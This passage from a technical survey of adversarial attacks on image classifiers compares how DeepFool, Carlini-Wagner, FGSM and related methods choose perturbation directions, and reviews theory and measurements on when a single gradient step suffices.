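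A line search along the same direction would stop at (0.353, −0.176), with a length of only 0.395. DeepFool stops once the prediction changes, without checking whether a shorter step would have been enough. It also overshoots under L∞, where it takes the signs of the gradient and divides the margin by the sum of the absolute slopes. This gives a step to (0.667, −0.667), which is on FGSM's ray but well past the 0.429 that a line search needs.

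Changing the coefficient −2 in the margin to +0.5 doesn't affect the margin near the origin, so the first step is again (0.8, −0.4). But the slope past the bend is now gentler than in the linear approximation, so the margin at the new point is still 0.475. DeepFool computes a second gradient there, (0, 1), and takes a second step of (0, −0.475). The total perturbation is (0.8, −0.875), with a length of 1.186.

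This point lies exactly on the boundary, with a margin of zero. The overshoot multiplies the perturbation by 1.02, which pushes the point across the boundary to a margin of −0.0175.

With the changed margin, turning gives DeepFool a shorter perturbation than a line search along the first direction would. The line search would have to continue to (1.75, −0.875), a length of 1.957, because beyond the bend x₁ has no effect and only x₂ lowers the margin. DeepFool's perturbation is still not the shortest that succeeds. The shortest is (0.5625, −0.875), with a length of 1.040, at the corner where the boundary itself bends.

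### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treated the search as an optimisation problem with a target class t. They wanted the smallest δ for which the model classifies x + δ as t while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Standard optimisers can't handle the condition on the class directly, so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds, and added it to the squared length:

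minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here Zᵢ is the score of class i before the model converts the scores into probabilities. The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. It is zero when the two are equal and negative when the target's score is higher.

The constant κ is the confidence. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target class's score equals the highest other score, and after that only the squared length matters. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target leads by 5. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their smallest perturbations and higher values for perturbations meant to transfer.

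Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven candidates, whose mean perturbations differed by up to a factor of three. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had used most, did worst. They attribute this to the constant c. The average gradient of the cross-entropy version was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, some 500,000 times larger. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the optimiser moves quickly towards the target regardless of the perturbation's length. A difference of scores changes at a steadier rate, so one c can work for the whole search.

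Carlini and Wagner recommend using the smallest c that succeeds, which they find with a modified binary search. For one objective on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but became less effective. In their comparison of objectives, they tried 20 values of c for each input and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, a total of 200,000 gradients per input. They acknowledged that this was generous, since the optimiser usually came within 5% of its best result in 1,000 steps.

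Two further choices affect the path that the perturbation takes. One is a change of variables that keeps every pixel valid without clipping:

δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so xᵢ + δᵢ lies between 0 and 1 whatever value the optimiser gives wᵢ. But the same small change in wᵢ moves a pixel at 0.5 about 13 times as far as a pixel at 0.98.

The other choice is the optimiser, Adam, which scales each component's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adam's first step changes almost every wᵢ by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster.

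To avoid poor local minima, the attack can also start from several random points near the original image, at a distance no greater than the size of the best perturbation found so far. At the end, it rounds the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, a greedy search changes one pixel at a time until it does.

The L∞ version needs a different length term, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest component. Gradient descent on this norm lowers that component until another becomes the largest, and can oscillate between them. Carlini and Wagner penalise every component by the amount it exceeds a threshold, which they reduce by 10% after each successful round.

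### Carlini-Wagner on the example

The example has two classes and no pixel limits, so an attacker can optimise δ directly. With κ = 0 the objective is

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) analyses this untargeted form. While the model still classifies the input correctly, the descent direction is −2δ − c·∇m. The first term pulls the input back towards the original, and the second pushes it towards an error. Once the model misclassifies the input, only the −2δ term remains.

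With the original margin, c = 0.5 and very small plain gradient steps from zero, the perturbation first moves along (1, −0.5), as DeepFool does, until it reaches the bend at (0.167, −0.083). There the push changes to favour raising x₂, and the path turns towards the boundary. It reaches the boundary near (0.307, −0.024) with a length of 0.308, already less than the line search's 0.395. The push and the pull then hold the perturbation at the boundary while it slides to (0.275, 0.083), where its length is 0.287, the true minimum for this margin.

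Rottmann and colleagues prove more generally that a successful L2 attack of this kind converges to a stationary point on the class boundary if the network's scores are piecewise linear and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The attack can't settle beyond the boundary, because the objective there is just the squared length of the perturbation, and moving back toward the original input always reduces it. The stationary point may not be the closest point on the boundary, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds.

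The attack in this example can also fail. With c = 0.2, the pull balances the push at (0.1, −0.05), before the bend. The optimiser stops there with an objective of 0.188, and the model still classifies the input correctly. The objective is lower at (0.275, 0.083), where it equals 0.083, but that point is past the bend, and the optimiser never gets a gradient from that side. Starting from zero, the attack crosses the bend only if c is above 1/3.

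With the changed margin, c has to be above about 2.3 before the attack reaches the minimum, so the 0.5 that worked for one model fails on another. The best L2 lengths that the attacks find are these:

| Method | Original margin | Changed margin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, before overshoot | 0.894 (one gradient) | 1.186 (two gradients) |
| Line search along the first gradient | 0.395 (one gradient) | 1.957 (one gradient) |
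| Carlini-Wagner, small steps and a suitable c | 0.287 (one gradient per step) | 1.040 (one gradient per step) |

The slope beyond the bend determines which of the two methods that need less computation does better. If the margin falls faster there than the first gradient predicts, the length of the perturbation matters most, so the line search does better. DeepFool benefits from its second direction when the margin falls more slowly than predicted.

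### L-BFGS and the saliency map

L-BFGS, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), is the forerunner of Carlini-Wagner. It minimises the sum of the target-class loss and a constant c times the perturbation's length, within the valid pixel range, using an optimiser that estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients. The paper's "line-search" is over c, so each new value starts a new optimisation that may find a new direction, unlike a search over lengths along one ray. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) writes L-BFGS, the iterative sign method and Carlini-Wagner in a common form, where each step updates the current image using the gradient at that image, so all three recompute the direction.

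*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes a saliency-map attack that changes only a small share of the pixels. The attack computes the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel, then looks for the pixels that would most raise the target's score while lowering the others. In the version that Carlini and Wagner summarise, it scores pixels in pairs, changes the best pair and repeats until the model predicts the target or too many pixels have changed. Because the attack sets each changed pixel to its minimum or maximum, later steps must use other pixels, so the direction of the total perturbation changes at every step.

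The perturbation's direction would change even if the gradients didn't. An attacker could compute the gradients once, rank all the pixels by them, and change the pixels in that order. The perturbation after ten pixels would still point in a different direction from the perturbation after two. So an attack can use gradients from a single point and still not have the form δ = εV with a fixed V.

Agarwal and colleagues introduce DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in the same paragraph as FGSM, right after saying that fixed-direction attacks are widely used. The paper never classifies either attack, though a reader could infer from this placement that both are fixed-direction. Neither algorithm fits the paper's formula.

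### Does the class belong to the algorithm or to one run?

Taken literally, the 2018 definition applies to a single run of an attack, since we can only tell whether the direction stayed constant by running it. But the paper excludes the iterative sign method because the gradient's direction "could be changed" at each step, which is a property of the algorithm.

DeepFool's class depends on whether we classify individual runs or the algorithm. On the original margin, it stopped after one step, so that run had a fixed direction. On the changed margin, its direction changed between steps. If we classify runs, the same code is a fixed-direction attack on one model and a recomputed-direction attack on the other, and we can't tell which until we run it. If we classify the algorithm, DeepFool is a recomputed-direction attack in both cases, because it would have used a new gradient if the first step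 had failed.

Momentum raises the same problem. In the example, the momentum method stays on FGSM's ray at μ = 1 but turns away from it at μ = 0.4, so classifying attacks by how they behave in a given run would put the same method in different classes depending on μ.

Affine classifiers are the extreme case because their gradients are the same at every input. With two classes, the iterative sign method repeats the same step T times, and if each step has size ε/T, it ends exactly where FGSM does. DeepFool reaches the boundary in one step, regardless of the number of classes. Both algorithms allow the direction to change, but in these cases the perturbation follows a straight line.

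An iterative attack can change direction even on a linear model, where each class score has a constant slope. With three or more classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of the slopes towards the different wrong classes, weighted by the model's probabilities. As the input moves, those probabilities change, which can change the gradient's direction. Ozbulak and colleagues derive a similar result for targeted attacks on neural networks. While the model is confident in its original class, the gradient depends almost entirely on that class and the target, but at lower confidence it also depends on the other classes.

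Classifying the algorithm is the better rule, as with the iterative methods so far, because a reader can check the label from the code. The label doesn't show how much the direction changed during a particular run, which could matter a great deal for DeepFool. If its runs usually end within two iterations, many may have used only one direction, and on those inputs any advantage over FGSM can't come from recomputing the direction.

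### Does "direction" mean the step or the total perturbation?

The formula δ = εV describes the total perturbation, whereas the iterative sign method is excluded because of the gradient used for each step. The two criteria agree for FGSM because it takes only one step, starting from the original input.

The direction of the step and the direction of the total perturbation can differ when a random start precedes a single gradient step. Suppose the random offset in the example is (−0.1, 0.2). The gradient signs there are (1, −1), so a step of size α gives a total perturbation of (−0.1 + α, 0.2 − α). With α = 0.1 the total is (0, 0.1), which points up. With α = 0.2 it is (0.1, 0), which points right. Increasing α from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore turns the total perturbation by 90°, even though the step's direction stays constant.

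Doubling the whole budget can also change the step's direction. If the offset is half the budget in each component, a budget of 0.1 puts the starting point at (0.05, 0.05), before the bend, where the signs are (1, −1). A budget of 0.2 puts it at (0.1, 0.1), past the bend, where the signs are (1, 1). The attack computes one gradient in each case, but no single V works for both budgets.

The step direction can also change while the direction of the total perturbation stays fixed. If Carlini-Wagner starts from zero and takes plain gradient steps on a two-class affine model, without the change of variables, the total perturbation stays on one ray because the misclassification term and the distance penalty both act along it. The steps reverse whenever the perturbation crosses the boundary. With Adam or the change of variables, the path can leave the ray, although the ideal solution is still on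 it as long as no pixel reaches its limit.

With momentum, the direction of the latest step and the direction of the total perturbation can change by very different amounts within one run. In the example with μ = 0.4, the last step turns by 90°, from (1, −1) to (1, 1), but the total perturbation turns by only about 18° because three earlier steps still make up most of it.

A finished perturbation can't show whether an attack's direction was fixed, because any vector is a length times a direction. The formula becomes a test only when the attacker varies a parameter that controls the length. For Carlini-Wagner, the natural choice is κ. In the example, raising κ from 0 to 1 moves the best perturbation from (0.275, 0.083) to (0.459, 0.138), along the same ray. The test therefore misleadingly classifies the attack as fixed-direction, although the attack found that direction only by turning at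 the bend and again at the boundary.

We can avoid this mistake by checking whether a later gradient can change the next step. By this test, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and momentum belong in the recomputed class. For one-gradient attacks, we also need to check the total perturbation, which distinguishes FGSM from a random start followed by one step. The table below applies both checks. The assignments marked "2018 paper" come from Agarwal and colleagues, and the others are inferences from the algorithms. The 2018 paper's experiments also include the line search, since they look for the smallest ε at which FGM or FGSM succeeds.

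| Attack | How it sets the direction | What it optimises | Gradients per input | Class | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM and FGSM | Gradient, or its signs, at the original input | Loss at a given ε | 1 | Fixed | 2018 paper |
| Line search along either | As above | Length along one ray | 1 | Fixed | 2018 paper |
| Random start, then one sign step | Signs at a random nearby point | Loss within ε | 1 | Unclear: the step is fixed, the total is not | Inferred |
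| Iterative sign method (BIM, I-FGSM) | Signs at each new point | Loss within ε | T | Recomputed | 2018 paper |
| PGD with R random starts | Signs at each new point | Loss within ε | R × T | Recomputed | Inferred |
| Momentum method (MI-FGSM) | Signs of a running total of gradients | Loss within ε | T | Recomputed | Inferred |
| DeepFool | Towards the nearest linearised boundary at each new point | Length of the perturbation | Iterations × classes compared; with two classes, 1 per iteration | Recomputed | Inferred |
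| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Gradient of the objective at each new point, scaled by Adam | Squared length plus c·f | Steps × values of c × starts | Recomputed | Inferred |
| L-BFGS | Gradient at each new point, adjusted for curvature | c × length plus target loss | At least 1 per iteration, for each c | Recomputed | Inferred |
| Saliency map | Most useful pixels at each step | Target's score, with few pixels changed | One set of class-score gradients per step | Recomputed | Inferred |

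## Theory: when one gradient is enough

Recomputing the gradient helps an attacker only if the gradient changes between the original input and the edge of the perturbation budget. For a linear score, the gradient never changes. For a smooth loss, bounded curvature limits how much the attacker can gain by recomputing. For some networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that a single gradient is enough to find an adversarial example.

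### The best step for a linear score

Let g be the input gradient at the original input x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

where g · δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. An attacker who relies on this approximation wants the δ within the budget that makes g · δ as large as possible.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can maximise each product separately, which gives FGSM's step, ε · sign(g). This step raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the gradient's L1 norm.

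An L2 budget limits the total length of δ to ε, and g · δ is largest when δ has that length and points along the gradient. This is the normalised FGM step, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which gives g · δ = ε‖g‖₂.

If the score is linear, the approximation has no error and g is the same at every input. The gain from any series of steps is g · δ, where δ is the sum of the steps. The single best step already maximises this gain, so recomputing the gradient cannot increase it.

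The raw gradient, which Agarwal and colleagues consider the most effective direction, is therefore best only at equal L2 length, and the formulas show by how much. The table compares the two directions at equal size. D is the number of components of g, and ‖g‖∞ is its largest absolute entry.

| Direction | Gain at L∞ size ε | Gain at L2 length ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the gradient | ε‖g‖₁ | ρ‖g‖₁/√D |
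| Gradient itself | ε‖g‖₂²/‖g‖∞ | ρ‖g‖₂ |

Suppose the gradient is (4, −3). At L∞ size ε, a perturbation along the signs of the gradient increases the linearized loss by 7ε, and one along the gradient itself increases it by 6.25ε. At L2 length ρ, the increases are 4.95ρ for the signs and 5ρ for the gradient. The differences can be much larger with more components. If the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient were independent draws from a zero-mean normal distribution, the sign perturbation would increase the linearized loss about three times as much as the gradient perturbation at equal L∞ size, and about 20% less at equal L2 length.

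Agarwal and colleagues also support the claim with experiments. They compared FGM with FGSM on 13 combinations of model and dataset, at four noise levels each, and FGM caused more errors in all 52 comparisons. At the lowest noise level, the error rate of DenseNet-161, an ImageNet classifier, rose from 22.9% to 70.6% under FGM and to 64.8% under FGSM. The linear approximation predicts this result when perturbations are measured by their L2 norm, as they are in the paper. However, the paper's FGM formula doesn't normalise the gradient, so the two attacks may have used perturbations of different sizes. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about which direction is better.

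Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument against using the sign of the gradient in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*. They calculate the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g) as ‖g‖₁/(√D‖g‖₂), which is close to 1 when the entries of g have similar sizes and can fall almost to 1/√D when a few are much larger than the rest. They call this angle a bias and replace each sign step with a gradient step of the same L2 length, clipped to the L∞ budget.

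On a linear loss, before any clipping, their replacement gains more per step only because its largest components change by more than the sign step allows. Once both attacks have used the whole L∞ budget, neither can gain more than ε‖g‖₁, which FGSM reaches in one step. Any lasting advantage under L∞ must therefore come from the curvature of the loss.

### How much a changing gradient can add

Suppose the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most β. For any two inputs u and v within the budget,

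‖∇L(u) − ∇L(v)‖₂ ≤ β‖u − v‖₂

A linear loss has β = 0. For an L2 perturbation of length ρ, the β-smoothness assumption limits both how far the gradient can turn and how much loss the attacker can gain by following it.

To bound the turn, write the gradient at the new point as g + e, where e has a length of at most βρ. If we draw g as an arrow, the new gradient ends somewhere in a ball of radius βρ around the arrow's tip. The angle between the two is largest when the new gradient just touches the side of the ball. This makes a right-angled triangle with g as its longest side and βρ opposite the angle θ, so

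sin θ ≤ βρ/‖g‖₂

This holds only if βρ is smaller than ‖g‖₂. Otherwise the ball includes the origin, and the new gradient could be zero or point in any direction.

To bound the loss, follow the straight line from x to x + δ. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most βtρ, so the slope along the line differs from g · δ by at most βtρ². Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

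|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ| ≤ βρ²/2

Therefore, no perturbation of length up to ρ can raise the loss by more than ρ‖g‖₂ + βρ²/2, and a single step of length ρ along the gradient raises it by at least ρ‖g‖₂ − βρ²/2. Recomputing the gradient can therefore add at most the difference, βρ². The same limit applies to any other method of choosing a perturbation within the budget, including those that don't use gradients.

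If ‖g‖₂ = 2, β = 4 and ρ = 0.25, then βρ/‖g‖₂ is 0.5 and the gradient turns by at most 30°. One step raises the loss by at least 0.375 and the best perturbation raises it by at most 0.625, so recomputing the direction adds at most 0.25.

A slightly longer argument gives a tighter bound. If the attacker ends a distance s from where the single step ends, the linear part of the gain falls by at least ‖g‖₂s²/(2ρ), and the change in the gradient can make up at most βρs. The net gain is therefore at most β²ρ³/(2‖g‖₂), the value at s = βρ²/‖g‖₂. In the example, this bound is 0.0625, a quarter of the simpler one.

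| Length ρ | Linear gain, ρ‖g‖₂ | Largest turn | Most that recomputing adds, βρ² | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.125 | 7° | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 14° | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 30° | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No limit | 1 | 0.5 |

Doubling the perturbation's length doubles the linear gain but multiplies the tighter bound by eight. If the curvature stays about the same, recomputing the direction should therefore matter little at small budgets and much more at large ones.

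A small difference in loss can still decide whether an attack succeeds. If the model changes its answer when the loss rises by 0.52 and the single step raises it by only 0.50, the attack fails, but recomputing the gradient may add the missing 0.02.

The bounds are also much less useful for L∞ budgets. The common budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, so with β = 4 and ‖g‖₂ = 2 the gradient could turn by any angle. The loss would need to be much flatter for the bounds to be useful at that budget, and we can only learn how flat it is on a trained network by measuring it.

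### Why ReLU networks break the assumption

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every class score is a linear function of the image and has a constant gradient. When a unit switches, the image crosses into another linear piece, and the gradient jumps.

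No finite β can describe such a jump, because two inputs on opposite sides of a border can be arbitrarily close while their gradients still differ by a fixed amount. In the example from the earlier sections, the loss gradient changes from (1, −0.5) to (5, 1.5) at the bend, a turn of about 43°.

Inside a piece, by contrast, the score has no curvature. An attacker who lowers the margin between two classes gains nothing by recomputing the gradient until the input crosses a border. (The gradient of cross-entropy over three or more classes can still turn there, as it can on a linear model.)

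What matters for a ReLU network is how many borders the perturbation crosses and how much the gradient jumps at each. If a network has thousands of units and each contributes little, the jumps may be small enough to behave like gradual curvature. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use a condition of this kind in place of smoothness:

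‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + v)‖₂ ≤ a + φ(‖v‖₂)

Here f is the network's output, φ increases with the distance moved, and a is an allowance for sudden jumps. They prove such an inequality for ReLU networks with random weights, where a shrinks as the network gets wider. If the right-hand side is small compared with the gradient, one gradient gives almost the right direction throughout the region.

### One gradient step on random networks

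Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with d input components and k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ · x)

The sum runs over the hidden units. The entries of each weight vector wₗ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, each aₗ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The input x is any fixed vector of length √d, so its components are typically about 1 in size.

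A random linear score, f(x) = w · x, shows why the network is so easy to fool. The products wᵢxᵢ have random signs and mostly cancel, so the score is usually about 1 in size. The attacker moves every component in the direction that pushes the score toward the opposite sign, so the changes add up. A step of length 1 along w changes the score by about 1, enough to flip the sign of a typical score. For a CIFAR-10 image, where √d is about 55, this step is about 1.8% of the input's length. Under an L∞ budget, a change of about 0.023 per component has the same effect.

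Bubeck and colleagues prove a similar result for the network. For any chosen failure probability γ, one step along the gradient, of length at most a constant times √log(1/γ), changes the predicted class with probability at least 1 − γ. The perturbation's length is again about ‖x‖/√d. Earlier work by Daniely and Shacham used many gradient steps and applied only to networks with far fewer hidden units than input components.

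If ψ is smooth, the theorem holds for any number of hidden units from a constant up to nearly exponential in d. For ReLU, the number must be at least of the order of d·log²(d) and less than about exp(d^0.24).

The proof depends on the output f(x) having a size of about 1, on the gradient having a roughly constant length, and on the gradient hardly changing anywhere within a distance much smaller than √d. Suppose the attacker chooses a step that would change f by η if f were linear. Bubeck and colleagues show that the actual change differs from η by at most

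|η| · (largest change in the gradient within the step's length) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂

They choose η to be at least ten times the size of f(x) and show that the fraction is at most a tenth. The output therefore ends close to its target, well on the other side of zero.

For a smooth activation, this is the earlier curvature argument with β of about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input components. The gradient and the step keep roughly constant lengths as d grows, so the ratio βρ/‖g‖₂ shrinks, and so does the most an attacker could gain by recomputing the gradient.

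For ReLU, the proof has to count the hidden units that switch on or off instead. With 3,072 input components, a perturbation of length 1 at right angles to x, chosen without knowledge of the weights, switches about 0.6% of the hidden units. Their contributions to the gradient have random signs and partly cancel, so the gradient changes by only about a tenth of its length. But an attacker knows the weights, so the proof has to cover every possible perturbation at once, which leads to the conditions on the number of hidden units.

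Bubeck and colleagues also tested the result numerically, with what amounts to a line search along a fixed direction. For each input, they computed the gradient once and looked for the shortest step along it, up to a limit, that changed the sign of the output. They drew 100 random networks and 100 random inputs for each. With one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, the search succeeded every time. It also reached 100% success on networks with up to six hidden layers, but the deeper ones needed more input dimensions and hidden units.

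For ReLU networks of this type, the attacker may not even need the gradient at x. Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof would also work for a step along the sum of all aₗwₗ, which doesn't depend on the input. That fixed direction would then also be a universal perturbation.

### Wider, deeper and convolutional networks

Bartlett and colleagues extend the ReLU result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. One gradient step still works, with a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d, but the constant factor grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also show that some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and is unlikely to have adversarial examples.

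Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width. They show that the probability of success approaches 1 as the numbers of inputs and hidden units both grow without bound, at any relative rate. The activation only has to be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. The step length can grow arbitrarily slowly, so the perturbation can be only slightly larger than order ‖x‖/√d. They also prove a version for deeper networks.

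Montanari and Wu's proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not throughout the surrounding region. The gradient depends on the network's random weights, which makes this harder to prove than it would be for an independent direction. They therefore separate the part of the first-layer weights that acts on x from the part at right angles to it. At x, the slope of every activation depends only on the first part. The second part is independent of those slopes, so they can treat it as new random numbers when calculating the step's effect.

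The theorem shows that a fixed-direction attack succeeds with a small perturbation, but because of this weaker requirement, it doesn't limit how much the gradient changes in other directions. A recomputed-direction attack might therefore still find a shorter perturbation. The proof by Bubeck and colleagues does limit the gradient's change, because it shows that the gradient is nearly constant in the whole region.

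Until recently, these theorems covered only fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, apply the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) shows that random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth also have adversarial examples close to a given input. The proof uses a geometric property of high-dimensional spaces. If two classes each occupy a substantial share of a set such as a sphere, almost every point in the set is close to both.

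This proves that a small perturbation exists but gives no method for finding it, so it doesn't show that one gradient is enough. The perturbation's size also depends on the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has three, which is far too few for the bound to be useful.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step changes the class with probability at least 0.95 in a sufficiently large random convolutional network. If most input components are not close to zero, the size of the perturbation is of order ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the number of components, which is essentially the smallest possible.

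Like the earlier proofs, this one shows that the gradient has a reasonable length and changes little near the input. This requires a bound on how much a random convolution can stretch its input. A convolution acts on each frequency of the input separately, so the proof splits the input into frequencies and bounds the stretching for each.

The theorem requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU networks. It also requires a constant number of layers, and the number of channels (values at each position) can't increase too much from one layer to the next. Common image classifiers start with three colour channels and may have 64 after the first layer, so they don't fit this condition well.

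### Why trained networks remain an open case

All these theorems assume that the input is fixed before the weights are drawn at random. A trained network's weights depend on data, often on images similar to the one under attack. Training is also meant to increase the margin, so the attacker may need a longer step than on a random network. The curvature bounds weaken as the step gets longer, so a direction that is accurate over a short distance may not be accurate where the label changes.

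*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the one-step theorem to some trained networks. The result covers two-layer ReLU networks in the "lazy" regime, where training fits the data while moving each hidden unit's weights only slightly from their random starting values. Each unit's weights can move by at most a constant times 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. For inputs of length 1, one gradient step of order 1/√d changes the predicted class with high probability.

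The result holds for all networks within this distance of the starting weights at once, so no training method, including adversarial training, can produce a robust network if the weights stay this close. With a perturbation budget only slightly larger than the order of 1/√d, the error rate under attack is at least 90% for any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere.

These conditions are very restrictive in practice. The theorem requires at least d^2.4 hidden units, or about 230 million for a CIFAR-10 image, but no more than a constant times exp(d^0.24). If we set that constant to 1, the upper limit for CIFAR-10 is below 1,000, so no width satisfies both conditions. With the same constant, the upper limit reaches the lower one only when the input has about 3 million components. The restriction may come from the proof method more than from the networks, since simulations by Bubeck and colleagues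 found the one-step effect in random networks with only about 50 inputs.

The restriction to small weight changes is a more serious limitation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks became more robust when the researchers let the weights move further from their starting values. The theorem therefore covers the training regime in which its conclusion is most likely to hold. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks in general remain nearly linear.

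At least some trained networks do not behave as the theorems describe. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarial training with one-step attacks can make a network fairly robust to a single gradient step while multi-step attacks still fool it. For such a network, small adversarial perturbations exist, but the gradient at the original input doesn't lead to them.

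## Measurements along a fixed direction

The theorems don't determine how trained networks behave, but researchers can measure this, for example by moving an image along a fixed direction and recording the class scores at each point. If the scores keep changing at the rate predicted by the gradient at the original image, the attacker can choose the perturbation length from that gradient alone.

A trace of this kind records only the slope along the chosen direction V, while the full gradient has an entry for every input component. It can therefore show whether V works, but not whether another direction would work better from the current point. In the two-component example, the margin falls at a rate of 1.5 along FGSM's ray before the bend and 3.5 after it. The direction looks better than expected after the bend, even though the best sign for x₂ has reversed there.

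### Class scores along a line

Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, varying ε from negative to positive values, and plotted all ten class scores from a maxout network. Each unit in such a network returns the largest of several weighted sums, and this network had been trained without adversarial examples. They described the scores as "conspicuously piecewise linear". The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow range of ε around zero. Beyond that range, it stayed wrong over a wide span of ε, and its scores became more and more extreme.

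"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches of the line along the gradient sign direction, and that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. This would be ideal for a fixed-direction attack, because almost any sufficiently large ε would work. The paper's success rates are consistent with this conclusion. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

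A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so a trace along any line consists of straight pieces. The plot adds only that these pieces were long enough to see. It covers one digit, and it can't show how the gradient's components in other directions changed.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured how class scores changed as many images were moved along the same directions. They averaged the curvature of the decision boundary over a dataset and chose the directions in which it curved most. Along one such direction for the class "frog", the frog score of CIFAR-10 images rose roughly symmetrically on both sides of a central point. The score curves had nearly the same shape from image to image and mostly differed by a shift up or down.

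These responses are far from linear, but they are regular enough that an attacker who knew the direction would only have to choose a length. Finding the direction from one gradient could be harder, because a symmetric curve is flat at its centre, and the gradient at an image there has no component along that direction. Most images are probably not that close to the centre, since Jetley and colleagues found that FGSM and DeepFool perturbations had large components in the most curved directions.

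They also tested the effect of lengthening a fixed perturbation. They computed DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and applied them to a version of the network that shrinks each image from 227 to 200 pixels a side and then enlarges it back. The perturbations changed the prediction for only 33% of 2,000 images. Doubling their length raised this to 77%, and multiplying it by ten raised it to 98%, though the perturbations were still only about 2% as long as the images. For most of these images, the original direction still worked on the altered network, but the original perturbation was too short.

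### Computing every bend

Anyone who samples points along a line can miss bends between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced a method called ExactLine that finds all of them. Along a line, the input to each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate. If it is q at one end and r at the other, it crosses zero at the fraction

α = −q / (r − q)

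of the way along. If α is between 0 and 1, the unit switches on or off there. ExactLine cuts the line at every such point and passes the pieces to the next layer, where each is again a straight line, and so on to the output.

In the two-component example, the only unit's input is 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.25. Along FGSM's step to (0.4, −0.4), it rises from −0.25 to 0.15. It crosses zero at α = 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, so the bend is at (0.25, −0.25). The entire gradient is constant within each piece, so ExactLine also gives access to the components that an ordinary trace leaves out. ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

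To test the linear explanation of adversarial examples, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from an image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified. They counted the linear pieces, divided by the length of the line, and compared the result with a random perturbation of the same size. They ran the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One of the two sets of results gives these ratios:

| Training | Median ratio, FGSM to random | Middle half of the ratios |
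|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
| DiffAI, which trains for provable robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |

On normally trained networks, FGSM's direction typically crossed about a third more pieces than a random direction, though on roughly a quarter of the lines it crossed no more. Networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance.

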